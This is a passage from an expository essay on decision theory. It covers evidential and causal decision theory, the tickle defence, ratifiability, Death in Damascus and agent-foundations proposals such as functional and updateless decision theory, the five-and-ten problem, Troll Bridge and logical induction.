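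*Two-boxing is irrational* gives a different argument for taking one box. Once an agent thinks she will take both, she expects only $1,000. The only aim she can then give for her choice is to get more than she would have got by taking one box. According to the paper, this aim doesn't justify the choice. But the aim seems familiar. A patient who takes a painkiller wants to be in less pain than she would be without it, even if she expects to be in a lot of pain.

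Both sides can advise someone the predictor hasn't yet examined to become a person who will take one box. Becoming such a person causes the predictor to fill the box, so CDT favours it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a causal theorist who accepts this and still calls the later act of taking one box irrational. Parfit takes the same position on the man who drank the drug, and it makes CDT self-effacing for anyone who expects to meet such predictors.

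### The tickle defence

Critics of EDT often use a medical case in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but some people have a lesion that both gives them cancer and makes them love smoking. Smoking is then evidence of the lesion, though it does no harm. EDT seems to require people to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid this bad news.

Ellery Eells argued in 1981 and 1982 that this is a mistake about the evidence the smoker has. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke only by giving them a craving, and that they can feel the craving (the "tickle" of the defence's name). In a population of 200, the numbers might look like this:

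| | Smoke | Don't smoke | Get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the craving | 80 | 20 | 50% of each group |
| Don't have the craving | 20 | 80 | 10% of each group |

Overall, 42 of the 100 smokers get cancer, but only 18 of the 100 non-smokers do. If smoking is worth 1 and cancer −100, someone who knows only these totals should value smoking at −41 and abstaining at −18. But a woman who feels the craving knows that her risk is 50 per cent whether she smokes or not. For her, smoking is worth −49 and abstaining −50, so EDT favours smoking.

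Newcomb's problem can have the same structure. Suppose the agent's beliefs and desires cause her choice and also led the predictor to its forecast. If she knows what she believes and wants, her choice gives her no further information about whether the opaque box is full, so the probability that it is full is the same for both acts. EDT then favours taking both boxes, because together they contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

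The defence requires agents to know a lot about themselves. Lewis objected that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't act on them, and that a theory of rational choice should cover these agents too. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they will combine to produce a choice. For example, if she isn't sure that she maximises expected utility, she learns something new when she finds herself reaching for one box.

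Eells responded with a version of the tickle defence in which deliberation takes time. *Metatickles and Ratificationism (1986)* describes its ideal agent, who calculates the values of the options, tentatively inclines towards one, recalculates in light of that inclination, and so on. Huttegger studies models of such deliberation in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Earlier writers had used similar models against the tickle defence, but he argues that it works if rational deliberation is adequately understood. His claim is modest, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that evidential and causal decision theory may still disagree if the predictor knows more than the agent does about how she decides. A predictor that is hardly ever wrong seems quite likely to know more.

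Even if the defence succeeds, it makes EDT a rather odd criterion for acts. Two women could face the same predictor, care equally about money and seem no different to an observer. EDT could still count taking both boxes as right for one and wrong for the other, because only the first knows her own mind.

### Decisions that survive being made

Jeffrey himself tried to bring EDT closer to CDT. In the 1983 edition of his book, he proposed that people make *ratifiable* decisions. A decision is ratifiable if the act it selects still has the highest expected utility when calculated with the probabilities the agent would have once she had finally decided on it.

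To apply the test, she has to imagine having decided and then consider each act, including the one she decided against, since she might slip or change her mind at the last moment. If the prediction is evidence only about her decision, a last-minute slip won't change the probability that the box is full.

| | Value of then taking one | Value of then taking both |
|---|---|---|
| She has decided to take one | 990,000 | 991,000 |
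| She has decided to take both | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Only the decision to take both boxes is ratifiable, because someone who has decided to take one box would do better to take both.

The result depends on the predictor not foreseeing slips. If the predictor forecasts her final act, including any slip, a woman who has decided to take both boxes but grabs only one has excellent evidence that she is rich. In that case only one-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey later conceded that his test doesn't make EDT agree with CDT in every case, and James Joyce argued in 2007 that the reasons for adopting the test are causal anyway. Paul Weirich and William Harper had meanwhile adapted ratifiability to CDT. In their version, an act is ratifiable if it has the highest causal expected utility on the supposition that the agent performs it.

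### Death in Damascus

Causal theorists needed something like ratifiability because of a story that Gibbard and Harper borrowed from literature. A man knows that he has an appointment with Death at midnight. He can spend the night in Damascus or Aleppo, and he will live if Death is in the other city. But Death predicts people's movements very well and has already chosen a city. Whichever city the man decides on, he then has reason to think that Death is waiting there and that he should go to the other one.

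Let survival be worth 10, and suppose the road to Damascus is bad enough to cost him 1. Let $p$ be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. He trusts Death's powers completely, so $p$ is also his credence that Death is in Aleppo. By CDT,

$$EU(\text{Aleppo}) = 10(1-p) \qquad\qquad EU(\text{Damascus}) = 10p - 1$$

If he is sure he will go to Aleppo, then Aleppo is worth 0 and Damascus 9. If he is sure he will go to Damascus, then Aleppo is worth 10 and Damascus −1. Neither city is ratifiable, because the other is worth more once he is sure of his choice. If $p$ is his probability of going to Aleppo, the two values are equal only when $10 - 10p = 10p - 1$. This gives $p = 0.55$, and both cities are then worth 4.5.

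In 1990, Brian Skyrms developed a theory of how an agent might reach such a point. In Hájek's summary in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), the agent begins undecided, with some credence in each option. She uses those credences to calculate the options' expected utilities, raises her credence in any option that looks better than her current mixture of options, and repeats. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows this procedure with the causal formula becomes steadily more confident that she will take both boxes. She also becomes more confident that the opaque box is empty, but that never makes taking only one box look better.

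For the man choosing between cities, a simple rule of this kind is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p + k\,\bigl[EU(\text{Aleppo}) - EU(\text{Damascus})\bigr] = p + k\,(11 - 20p)$$

where $k$ is how strongly he reacts. If he starts at 0.9 and $k$ is 0.02, his credence falls to 0.76, then 0.676, then about 0.63, and settles at 0.55. But if $k$ is 0.1, he goes from 0.9 to 0.2, back to 0.9, and so on until midnight. Each step multiplies his distance from 0.55 by $1 - 20k$, so he arrives only if $k$ is below 0.1. The theory's resting point doesn't depend on how the man thinks, but whether he ever gets there does.

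Andy Egan (2007) thought cases like this refuted CDT. In one of his examples, an assassin is deciding whether to shoot, and knows that people who pull the trigger tend to have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. Suppose a hit is worth 10, a miss −90 and not shooting 0. At first the assassin thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that he has the lesion, so shooting is worth $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 90 = 5$ and he should shoot. But once he is about to shoot, he may put the chance at 80 per cent, which makes shooting worth −70. Egan objected that CDT ignores this evidence and tells him to shoot.

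Frank Arntzenius (2008) and Joyce (2012) replied that he hasn't finished deliberating. He can get the evidence just by noticing which way he is leaning, and a rational agent would use it. His credence in the lesion should then settle at 10 per cent, where shooting is worth exactly 0 and he no longer prefers it. Arntzenius calls the result a mixed decision, which means ending deliberation with certain credences in one's options. After deliberating, the man in the story still has to go to one of the cities, and as soon as he has gone he will wish he had picked the other. Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the rationality of going there, and Joyce thinks it doesn't.

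Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's proposal relies on a wrong way of calculating expected utilities in many of these cases, and tentatively defends Joyce's. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both proposals because they hold that deliberation ought to settle on an option. Evidential theorists can't easily avoid the problem either. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extends Huttegger's model of the tickle defence to unstable decisions and finds that the model doesn't yield a resolute answer on a plausible account of the tickle.

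Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) raises a harder problem for the causal theorist. Suppose a merchant offers, for a small fee, to toss a coin that even Death can't predict and send the man to Aleppo on heads and Damascus on tails. The coin gives him a 50% chance of surviving wherever Death is. With the numbers above, it is worth $5 - 0.5 = 4.5$, minus the fee. But whatever the man believes about Death, the expected utilities of the two cities, $10(1-p)$ and $10p - 1$, average 4.5, so at least one city is worth 4.5 or more. By CDT he should therefore never pay for the coin, even though half of the people who pay survive and almost nobody else does.

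This resembles the question of why two-boxers aren't rich, but the two-boxer's answer doesn't work as well here. A two-boxer who gets $1,000 can say that taking one box would have left her with nothing. The man who refuses the coin and meets Death in Aleppo has no such defence, because Death was already there and the coin would have given him an even chance of going to Damascus. He can only say that going straight to Damascus would have been even better than using the coin.

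### What the norm is about

Plain CDT judges an act by the agent's credences when she chooses. A man therefore obeys it if he leaves for Damascus while $p$ is 0.9, or for Aleppo while $p$ is 0.2. Arntzenius and Joyce propose adding a requirement on those credences: the agent should not act until they take account of all the evidence freely available to her, including evidence about what she is likely to do.

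This doesn't yet require an agent to go through Skyrms's steps. A man who solves $11 = 20p$ in his head and a man who reaches 0.55 by forty small corrections end up with the same credences, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either route. But it does set a standard for the credences a man acts on, which his conduct doesn't reveal. Of three men in Aleppo at midnight, one may have reached 0.55, another may have stopped thinking too early, and the third may have followed the crowd.

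The balance at 0.55 also requires the man to be partly ignorant of how he will choose. At that point the two cities look equally good, so something other than expected utility has to determine which one he goes to. If he knows that he always breaks ties in favour of Aleppo, his credence that he will go there should jump to 1, and the tie disappears. This need for ignorance is in tension with the tickle defence, in which the agent had to know herself well.

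Some philosophers have tried to answer Egan by changing what decision theory evaluates. Adam Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that the objection fails if an agent's options are intentions, such as intending to shoot, rather than the bodily acts that may follow. The two can differ in value. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, driving through a flooded stretch of road would be the quickest way home, but deciding to do it may be a bad idea because the water may stop the car halfway. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, goes further and treats decision theory as a theory of rational decision making rather than rational acts. In some of his cases, a person can bring herself to do the best act only by revising her beliefs in an unusual way, so a norm for the act and a norm for the thinking again require different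 things.

These moves are not obviously wrong, but they give up an advantage of Mill's distinction, which let a utilitarian say that an act is right however the agent came to do it. If the norm is about intentions or whole episodes of decision making, a woman who does the right thing by accident hasn't satisfied it.

### Predicting one's own act

The analysis since the man set out for Aleppo has relied on $p$, his credence about what he will do. Some philosophers deny that he can have such a credence while he is still deciding. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd for people to assign probabilities to things they can bring about as they please.

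One of Spohn's arguments concerns bets. If the odds at which people will bet reflect their credences, the bets a woman accepts on whether she will order red wine should reflect her credence that she will. Suppose she slightly prefers white, and would need just over £1 to switch. She will pay £3 for a ticket that pays £5 if she orders red, because she can order red and gain £2. For the same reason, she will pay £30 for a ticket that pays £32. She accepts both bets although the odds are very different, and her earlier credence that she would order red doesn't affect either decision.

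Hájek accepts that such bets don't measure anything, but he thinks the problem is with the bets. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would probably lie awake worrying about it. A bet can interfere with the event it is about, but that doesn't show that nobody has a credence in that event.

Levi's main argument is more abstract. Suppose a rational agent has credences about what she will do and is certain that she will choose rationally. She then gives zero credence to taking any option that the principles of rational choice rule out. Levi holds that an option is open to an agent only if, for all she believes, she might take it. So the principles already allow every option open to her, and she cannot use them to narrow her options further.

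Hájek replies that a rational person can doubt that she will stay rational until the moment of choice. Even if she is sure that she will, she may not yet know which option is rational, which is why she is deliberating. He also rejects Levi's sense of "open", because someone who is certain that she won't drink a glass of petrol with dinner is still able to drink it.

Spohn also argued that credences about acts play no part in decisions, since people just choose the act they like best. This is true of deciding whether to take an umbrella, but not of Death in Damascus. The man believes that Death is in Aleppo if and only if he will go there, so he can't have a credence about Death without having the same credence about his own act. If he has neither credence, $10(1-p)$ is undefined and CDT gives no verdict.

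Joyce had defended such credences against Levi in 2002. He thinks CDT doesn't need them in general, but that a deliberating agent may have them. She needn't base them on her past record, because her decision is itself new evidence about what she will do. But he agrees with Levi that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". The man in the story doesn't reason like that, because he treats being likely to go to Aleppo as a reason to stay away.

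In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Vavova replies that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the view he attacks and the best argument for it. In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price try to say what is right about the view. Hájek had objected that it would be strange for credences to vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends. Liu and Price answer that this happens whenever someone takes time to update. In their example, Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. She found new evidence at lunch and is now pacing the garden, thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her credence as 75 per cent, and there is no other figure to report until she finishes thinking.

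Liu and Price draw their deeper argument from Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks you whether you believe it will rain, you normally think about the weather rather than your own psychology. Liu and Price hold that a person making up her mind answers "What am I going to do?" in the same way, by considering what to do. They imagine a guest-house owner asking a guest whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast today. While the guest is deciding, the second question only repeats the first.

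On this reading, much of the dispute is about words. Joyce's credences are partly formed intentions that the agent has because she has already deliberated somewhat, and Liu and Price don't object to those. They rule out only credences that she bases on evidence about herself, as an outsider would, while she is deciding. They could therefore allow Skyrms's procedure, but only if each new value of $p$ comes from the man's own leaning.

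But suppose a guard at the crossroads tells the man that nine out of ten travellers of his temperament go to Aleppo. Death might have used just this kind of information, so it would be strange for the man to ignore it when he thinks about where Death is. If he uses it, though, he is also predicting his own act from the outside. Liu and Price could reply that his credence about Death is suspended too, like Miss Marple's credence that the butler will strike again. But the man needs his credence in order to decide, so he can't wait for it as Miss Marple can.

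## Agent foundations from 2009: choosing an algorithm's output

A man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo can imagine both trips without a theory of what it means to imagine the one he won't take, but someone writing a program that makes decisions needs such a theory because she has to spell out every step. In 2009 this problem became a popular topic on LessWrong, a web forum that, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had started that February. Much of the later work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and people now call the field agent foundations.

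A chess program, for example, lists the moves it could make, estimates how good its position would be after each, and makes the move with the highest estimate. But the program is deterministic, so it was only ever going to make one of those moves, and it isn't obvious what its estimates for the other moves are about. This doesn't matter in chess, because the rules determine the position after any legal move, whether or not anyone makes it. The rules aren't enough if the program's surroundings include a copy of it or someone who has read its code. When the program evaluates a different move, should it assume that the copy would make a different move too?

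A causal agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor would rather be a one-boxer, and a computer program might be able to become one by rewriting its code. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the forum's wiki, describes such self-modification as inherently risky. It would therefore be safer for designers to start with a program that has no reason to change itself.

### Gloria and Reena

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) introduces Gloria, an imaginary agent built for problems whose outcome depends only on what sort of decision the agent makes, not on how or when the agent reaches it. Gloria works out what each sort of decision leads to, then makes the one with the best result. She therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

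Randy, a causal agent, calls out to Gloria that she would be $1,000 richer if she took both boxes. Yudkowsky points out that Gloria could be a short computer program that reads a description of the problem from a file. She would then have no belief that her hand can change what is in the box, though Randy may conclude that she does.

Another causal agent, Reena, can make binding resolutions. If she knows that a problem of this sort is coming, but not which one, her best option by her own standard is to resolve to do whatever Gloria would do. If the problem may arrive without warning, she should make the same resolution about all such problems. Reena judges algorithms only by their results, so she would abandon causal reasoning and resolve to pick options alphabetically if that led to more money.

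Yudkowsky wanted a general theory that would give Gloria's answers as a special case. He started from causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and added nodes for the outputs of abstract computations. One such node can have arrows both to an agent's act and to a forecast of it. An agent using timeless decision theory thinks of her decision as setting that node's value.

### Twins and termites

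Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017, develops the same idea. In their opening example, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

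These payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. Under CDT, the agent should defect, because she can't influence her twin and defecting adds $1,000 either way. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. Under FDT, she should ask which output of her decision function would be best. Her twin's function returns the same output as hers, so she compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, and cooperates.

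Cooperating is better even if the twins sometimes press the wrong button, as long as their acts agree more than 50.05 per cent of the time. This is the same threshold as for Newcomb's predictor.

EDT also favours cooperating, because cooperation is good news about the twin. FDT differs from EDT in which correlations it uses. Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, and buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. When an FDT agent imagines her function returning a different output, she also imagines changes in whatever depends on that function, but not in things that match it only by coincidence.

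They show the difference from EDT with a story about termites. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has an infestation that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if either the house is clean and she will pay, or the house is infested and she won't. She receives the letter.

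According to EDT, she should pay, since paying means her house is clean. The tickle defence doesn't help, because she would pay even if she knew her own mind perfectly. But suppose one house in ten has termites. Women who pay such letters and women who refuse both lose $100,000 on average to termites, and those who pay also lose $1,000 in the nine cases out of ten where the house is clean. Her payment has no effect on the termites, so she should refuse according to both FDT and CDT.

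In simplified notation, the three theories select the act $a$ that maximises the expected value of the outcome $V$ under different suppositions:

$$\text{EDT: } \mathbb{E}[V \mid x, a] \qquad \text{CDT: } \mathbb{E}[V \mid x, do(a)] \qquad \text{FDT: } \mathbb{E}[V \mid do(F(x)=a)]$$

Here $x$ is what the agent has observed, $F$ is her decision function, and *do* means setting a variable to a value and changing only what depends on it. The agent treats $x$ as a known fact in the formulas for EDT and CDT, but in the FDT formula $x$ only determines which output she is choosing.

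### One choice for every observation

Updateless decision theory (UDT) predates FDT and comes from Wei Dai's August 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, $S$, which receives a string $X$ containing all its memories and sensory data and has to return a string $Y$. The universe is a larger program that runs $S$, possibly in several places, and may also run other programs that are logically bound to return the same output as $S$. $S$ should return whichever $Y$ makes the universe run in the way $S$ prefers.

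Dai tested his algorithm on a problem Vladimir Nesov invented in March 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads. An agent who takes the result into account expects only to lose $100 by paying. But if she starts with $100, an agent who would pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while one who would refuse has $100 in both cases. Dai's algorithm pays because it still gives the tails case half the weight.

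The algorithm is called "updateless" because it never revises its probabilities, but it can still behave as if it did. In another of Dai's examples, it draws balls from an urn with five red and five white ones, and scores points for predicting their colours. If the first ball is red, the best prediction for the second is a 4 in 9 chance of red, which is also what an agent who updated her credences would predict. $S$ finds this prediction by looking for the outputs with the highest average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out.

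Dai's first version considered each input separately, which can go wrong. Suppose someone copies a program, gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and asks each to answer A or B without communicating. Each wins $10 if their answers differ, so the better answer for each copy is whichever one the other doesn't give. If both copies break the tie by answering A, they win nothing. In 2010 Dai proposed choosing the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. Two of the four possible mappings win, and one of them is "A for 1, B for 2". Both copies will pick the same winning mapping if they break ties the same way.

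McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised theory as

$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E) \qquad\qquad f^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_f EU(f)$$

where $f$ is a mapping from inputs to outputs, $E$ is a possible history of the world, and $M(f,E)$ is the probability of that history if the algorithm implements $f$. The algorithm works out $f^*$ before it receives any input. When $X$ arrives, it returns $f^*(X)$. McAllister notes that an algorithm that remembers $f^*$ never has to calculate an expected utility again, so from then on it could be a lookup table.

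This is very close to Russell and Subramanian's approach, which values a program by what its agent function achieves. The main difference is the environment. They could ignore what an agent would do after percepts that never occur. When the environment contains a predictor, those parts of the function matter, because someone can reward or punish the agent for what it would have done.

Choosing $f$ also raises the question of whose choice it is. A commenter on Dai's post imagined two people who each write an AI, knowing that the AIs will play a single Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. If it is rational for the people to defect, they should presumably write AIs that defect, even if that means adding an exception to an otherwise updateless algorithm. The commenter tentatively proposed an algorithm that does whatever its creator would have put in a giant table of answers. Another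 reader suggested calling this "pass the buck" decision theory.

### The ride into town

Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to formulate FDT in terms of whole policies, although most of their paper deals with single acts. Their version of Parfit's hitchhiker story shows what the two theories have in common. A woman is stranded in the desert, and dying there would be equivalent to losing $1,000,000. A motorist who detects lies 99 per cent of the time offers her a lift to the city for $1,000, which she would withdraw from a cash machine there.

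Once the woman is in the city, she gains nothing by paying, so by CDT she shouldn't pay. EDT gives the same answer, since she already knows she is safe and paying would only be news that she is poorer. If the motorist's guess about her is right 99 per cent of the time whichever sort of person she is, the expected losses are

$$\text{would pay: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}990$$

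$$\text{would not pay: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

She should therefore pay, according to FDT and UDT. Parfit had said that it would be rational to become someone who pays, but irrational to pay. FDT removes this discrepancy by using the same calculation to evaluate the act and the disposition. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a major advantage, because an FDT agent doesn't need to bind herself in advance.

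The drawback of FDT is that a woman at a cash machine has to imagine that she would probably be dead in the desert if she kept her money, even though she can see that she is alive. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who follow causal decision theory also imagine impossible things, such as an infallible predictor making a mistake. They are right that this makes it hard to reject FDT merely for being strange, but it doesn't establish which impossible situations an agent ought to imagine.

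### Fair problems

The main argument for FDT is that its followers end up better off. Schwarz summarises the argument this way in *On Functional Decision Theory*: FDT's proponents measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. This measure is sensible only if they exclude some problems. For example, if a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to everyone who uses EDT, EDT's followers will be rich, but that doesn't show that EDT is correct.

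Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair. They conjecture that FDT does at least as well as any rival in every fair problem. They say they haven't found an exception, but they have no proof.

They also admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while others may win. The problem seems fair by the definition, because the punishment depends only on behaviour, yet it is plainly rigged against her. They suggest comparing Fiona's result with how Carl, a causal agent, would do if the punisher had a copy of Carl instead. But nobody has a general method for translating a problem that is unfair to one agent into the equivalent problem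 for another.

Yudkowsky considers the causal theorists' objection that we make decisions in order to bring about good effects by acting, so a predictor who rewards people for how they decide is like one who rewards them for believing that the sky is green. He uses Parfit's story to reply that people constantly try to predict what others will do and treat them accordingly, so being rewarded for how one decides isn't an artificial side effect of decision making.

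That is a good answer, but the story is less clearly fair than it looks from the figures. The motorist detects lies, and a woman who sincerely expects to pay isn't lying in the desert. If she changes her mind at the cash machine, she has had the ride and keeps the $1,000. The story is fair only if the motorist in effect predicts what she will do.

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle that separates intending to act from acting. A billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make her ill for a day. He will pay her in the morning, and she doesn't have to drink it. If the brain scanner he uses really forecasts whether she will drink, she faces a fair problem much like the one in the desert. If it detects only her intention at midnight, the payment doesn't depend on whether she will drink. She would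 then do best by firmly intending at midnight to drink the toxin and forgetting about it by lunchtime.

When rewards depend on a program's internal computations, two programs with the same agent function can receive different rewards, so no ranking of agent functions can determine which program to install. A designer who knew what the environment rewarded could still compare programs directly, but the best one might be best only because someone happens to prefer its internal computations. The programs' rewards could also differ because one uses more electricity.

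### Who else is computing this?

FDT evaluates outputs, so in a fair problem it gives the same rating to any two programs that return the same act. An FDT agent still has to consider how things work inside, because she needs to know what else depends on her function before she can choose an output.

Suppose Fiona plays the twin's game against two opponents who have cooperated in every game so far. One runs Fiona's own program, and the other always cooperates. She should cooperate with the first, since defecting would leave her with $1,000, but defect against the second and collect $1,001,000. She can't tell which to do from a record of their past games alone.

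Those two programs would behave differently in some situations, so enough testing might tell them apart. Testing couldn't distinguish two lookup tables with identical entries. Suppose an engineer made one by running Fiona's program on every possible input and recording the results, while the other was filled in by coin tosses that happened, by an enormous fluke, to give the same entries. The engineer's table depends on Fiona's function because its entries were copied from her program's output, but the coin-toss table doesn't. If Fiona knows where the tables came from, then by FDT she should cooperate with the first and defect against the second, even though they have the same agent function.

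FDT is therefore a norm on behaviour, but applying it requires facts about how other things work internally, and sometimes about their histories. CDT also requires more than correlations, but scientists have well-developed methods for finding causes, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl has described how to infer causal diagrams from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nothing comparable exists for subjunctive dependence, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Their formula works only if someone supplies a diagram of what depends on the function.

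Drawing such a diagram requires saying what would be different if a function returned a different output. Philosophers call such suppositions *counterpossibles* because they are logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments needs an account of counterpossibles, and they discuss two attempts, one using diagrams and the other using proofs.

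Yudkowsky and Soares explain why an agent can't avoid counterpossibles by imagining that she used a different decision function. Using a different function is possible, but the predictor has studied her actual one. She would also have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if her actual function behaved like the other one, which is the same impossible supposition she was trying to avoid.

### Five dollars or ten

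In August 2010, Vladimir Slepnev described on LessWrong an agent that has its own source code and that of its world. The agent searches for proofs of statements such as "if I take this action, I will get this payoff", and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Copies and predictors of the agent need no special treatment, because the agent can prove that their outputs match its own.

The *five-and-ten problem* shows what can go wrong. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and keeps the bill it takes. In the version in Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2018), the agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5 I get $x$, and if I take $10 I get $y$". If it proves one in which $x$ is larger than $y$, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

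This looks safe, since taking $10 is the default. But suppose there is a proof of the statement $P$: "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get $0".

1. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is larger than 0, it takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In standard logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
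4. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent's own proof system can verify this, because steps 1 to 3 used only the source code and some logic.

In a theorem published in 1955, Martin Löb showed that if a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$", then it can prove $P$. So a proof of $P$ exists, and if the agent's search is long enough, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

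The agent made no logical error and everything it proved is true, but the statement about the $10 bill is true only because the agent acts on it. The agent uses complete and accurate information to reason about which bill is better, yet it violates a norm that a one-line program could satisfy by always taking the $10.

Isaac Levi's worry about people who predict their own choices has a counterpart for agents that search for proofs. Yudkowsky noted in 2010 that an agent who doesn't yet know her decision also doesn't know which of the worlds she imagines are impossible. But a proof-searching agent can prove, while it is still deciding, that it won't take a particular action. Any statement then follows from the supposition that it does take that action.

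### Repairs

To keep the agent from learning too much about its own choice, one repair makes it take a bill as soon as it finds a proof that it won't. People call this playing chicken with the universe. Suppose the system proved $P$, which implies that taking the $10 yields nothing. The world's source code implies that taking it yields $10, so the agent could prove that it won't take the $10. It would then take it, and the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, it can't prove $P$. The rule works in this problem, though it is odd for an agent to avoid bad reasoning by threatening to do whatever it proves it won't do.

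Another repair is to have the agent act at random occasionally, say once in a thousand decisions, so that no act is impossible and it can learn what each one leads to. But an act may have different consequences when it happens by accident than when the agent chooses it. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example against EDT. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she decided, and then she needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she always decides on the $1, she gets the $100 only when a ray has hit her, and ends up $900 worse off. She correctly believes that people like her lose money when they take the $100, so she keeps taking the $1.

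One could also have the agent forget some of what it knows about itself, so that several acts are consistent with what it still knows, but it is hard to say how much it should forget. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* distinguishes asking which decision maximises utility from asking which decision maximises utility for a utility maximiser. An outsider comparing the two bills can consider the agent taking either one, but an agent that still knows it maximises utility has only one case to consider, since no utility maximiser takes the $5.

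Demski published a harder case, Troll Bridge, in 2019, and credited most of the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay where it is, which is worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up, for a result of −10, if the agent crosses and the agent's proof system is inconsistent. (An inconsistent system proves everything, including that crossing is a good idea, so the troll in effect punishes crossing for a bad reason.)

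The agent could cross safely, because its system is consistent. But suppose it could prove "if I cross, I get −10". It would then cross only if it also proved that crossing was better, and if it proved both things about an act it then took, its system would be inconsistent. In that case the troll would blow up the bridge, and the agent would get −10. So if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem it is provable, and the agent doesn't cross. Playing chicken doesn't help, because the agent would find a proof that it won't cross, and then cross, only if the system were inconsistent.

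The agent's actual payoff depends only on whether it crosses. The troll does respond to the agent's logic, but because that logic is sound, he never has anything to punish. A program that crossed without thinking would get 10. The troll therefore shouldn't be dismissed as another mind reader who rewards an agent for its thoughts.

### Prices for unproved sentences

Most reasoning about complicated programs yields degrees of confidence rather than proof. Dai had simply assumed that his algorithm had a "mathematical intuition" that assigned probabilities to claims it couldn't prove. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide one, because it requires a credence of 1 in every theorem, as Newell's knowledge level did. No program can give every theorem of arithmetic a credence of 1 and every refutable sentence a credence of 0.

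In 2016 Garrabrant and four colleagues published *logical induction*, a norm that a program can meet. It treats credences as prices. Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence in a growing list. Traders buy and sell contracts on the sentences at those prices, and a contract pays 1 if its sentence turns out to be true. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner satisfies the norm if no trader that a reasonably fast program could run exploits it.

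For example, suppose every sentence in an easily recognised series is provable, but the proofs are long and the reasoner keeps pricing the sentences at 0.3. A trader who buys a contract on each one makes 0.7 whenever a proof arrives. To avoid these losses, the reasoner must learn to price such sentences near 1, often well before it sees the proofs. Now suppose it also prices sentences of the form "the nth digit of π is 7" at 0.3 for large n. If no fast program can find a pattern in those digits, about one in ten will be 7, so a trader who sells these contracts makes 0.2 on average. The price must therefore settle near 0.1.

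Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner exists by describing one. Each day it simulates a growing list of traders and looks for prices at which the traders together can't make an appreciable profit. It is far too slow for practical use, but any other program whose prices couldn't be exploited would satisfy the norm equally well, however it computed them.

The norm applies to beliefs over unlimited time and allows any finite number of mistakes, so a reasoner could have ridiculous beliefs for a trillion days and still satisfy it. Asymptotic bounded optimality has the same weakness.

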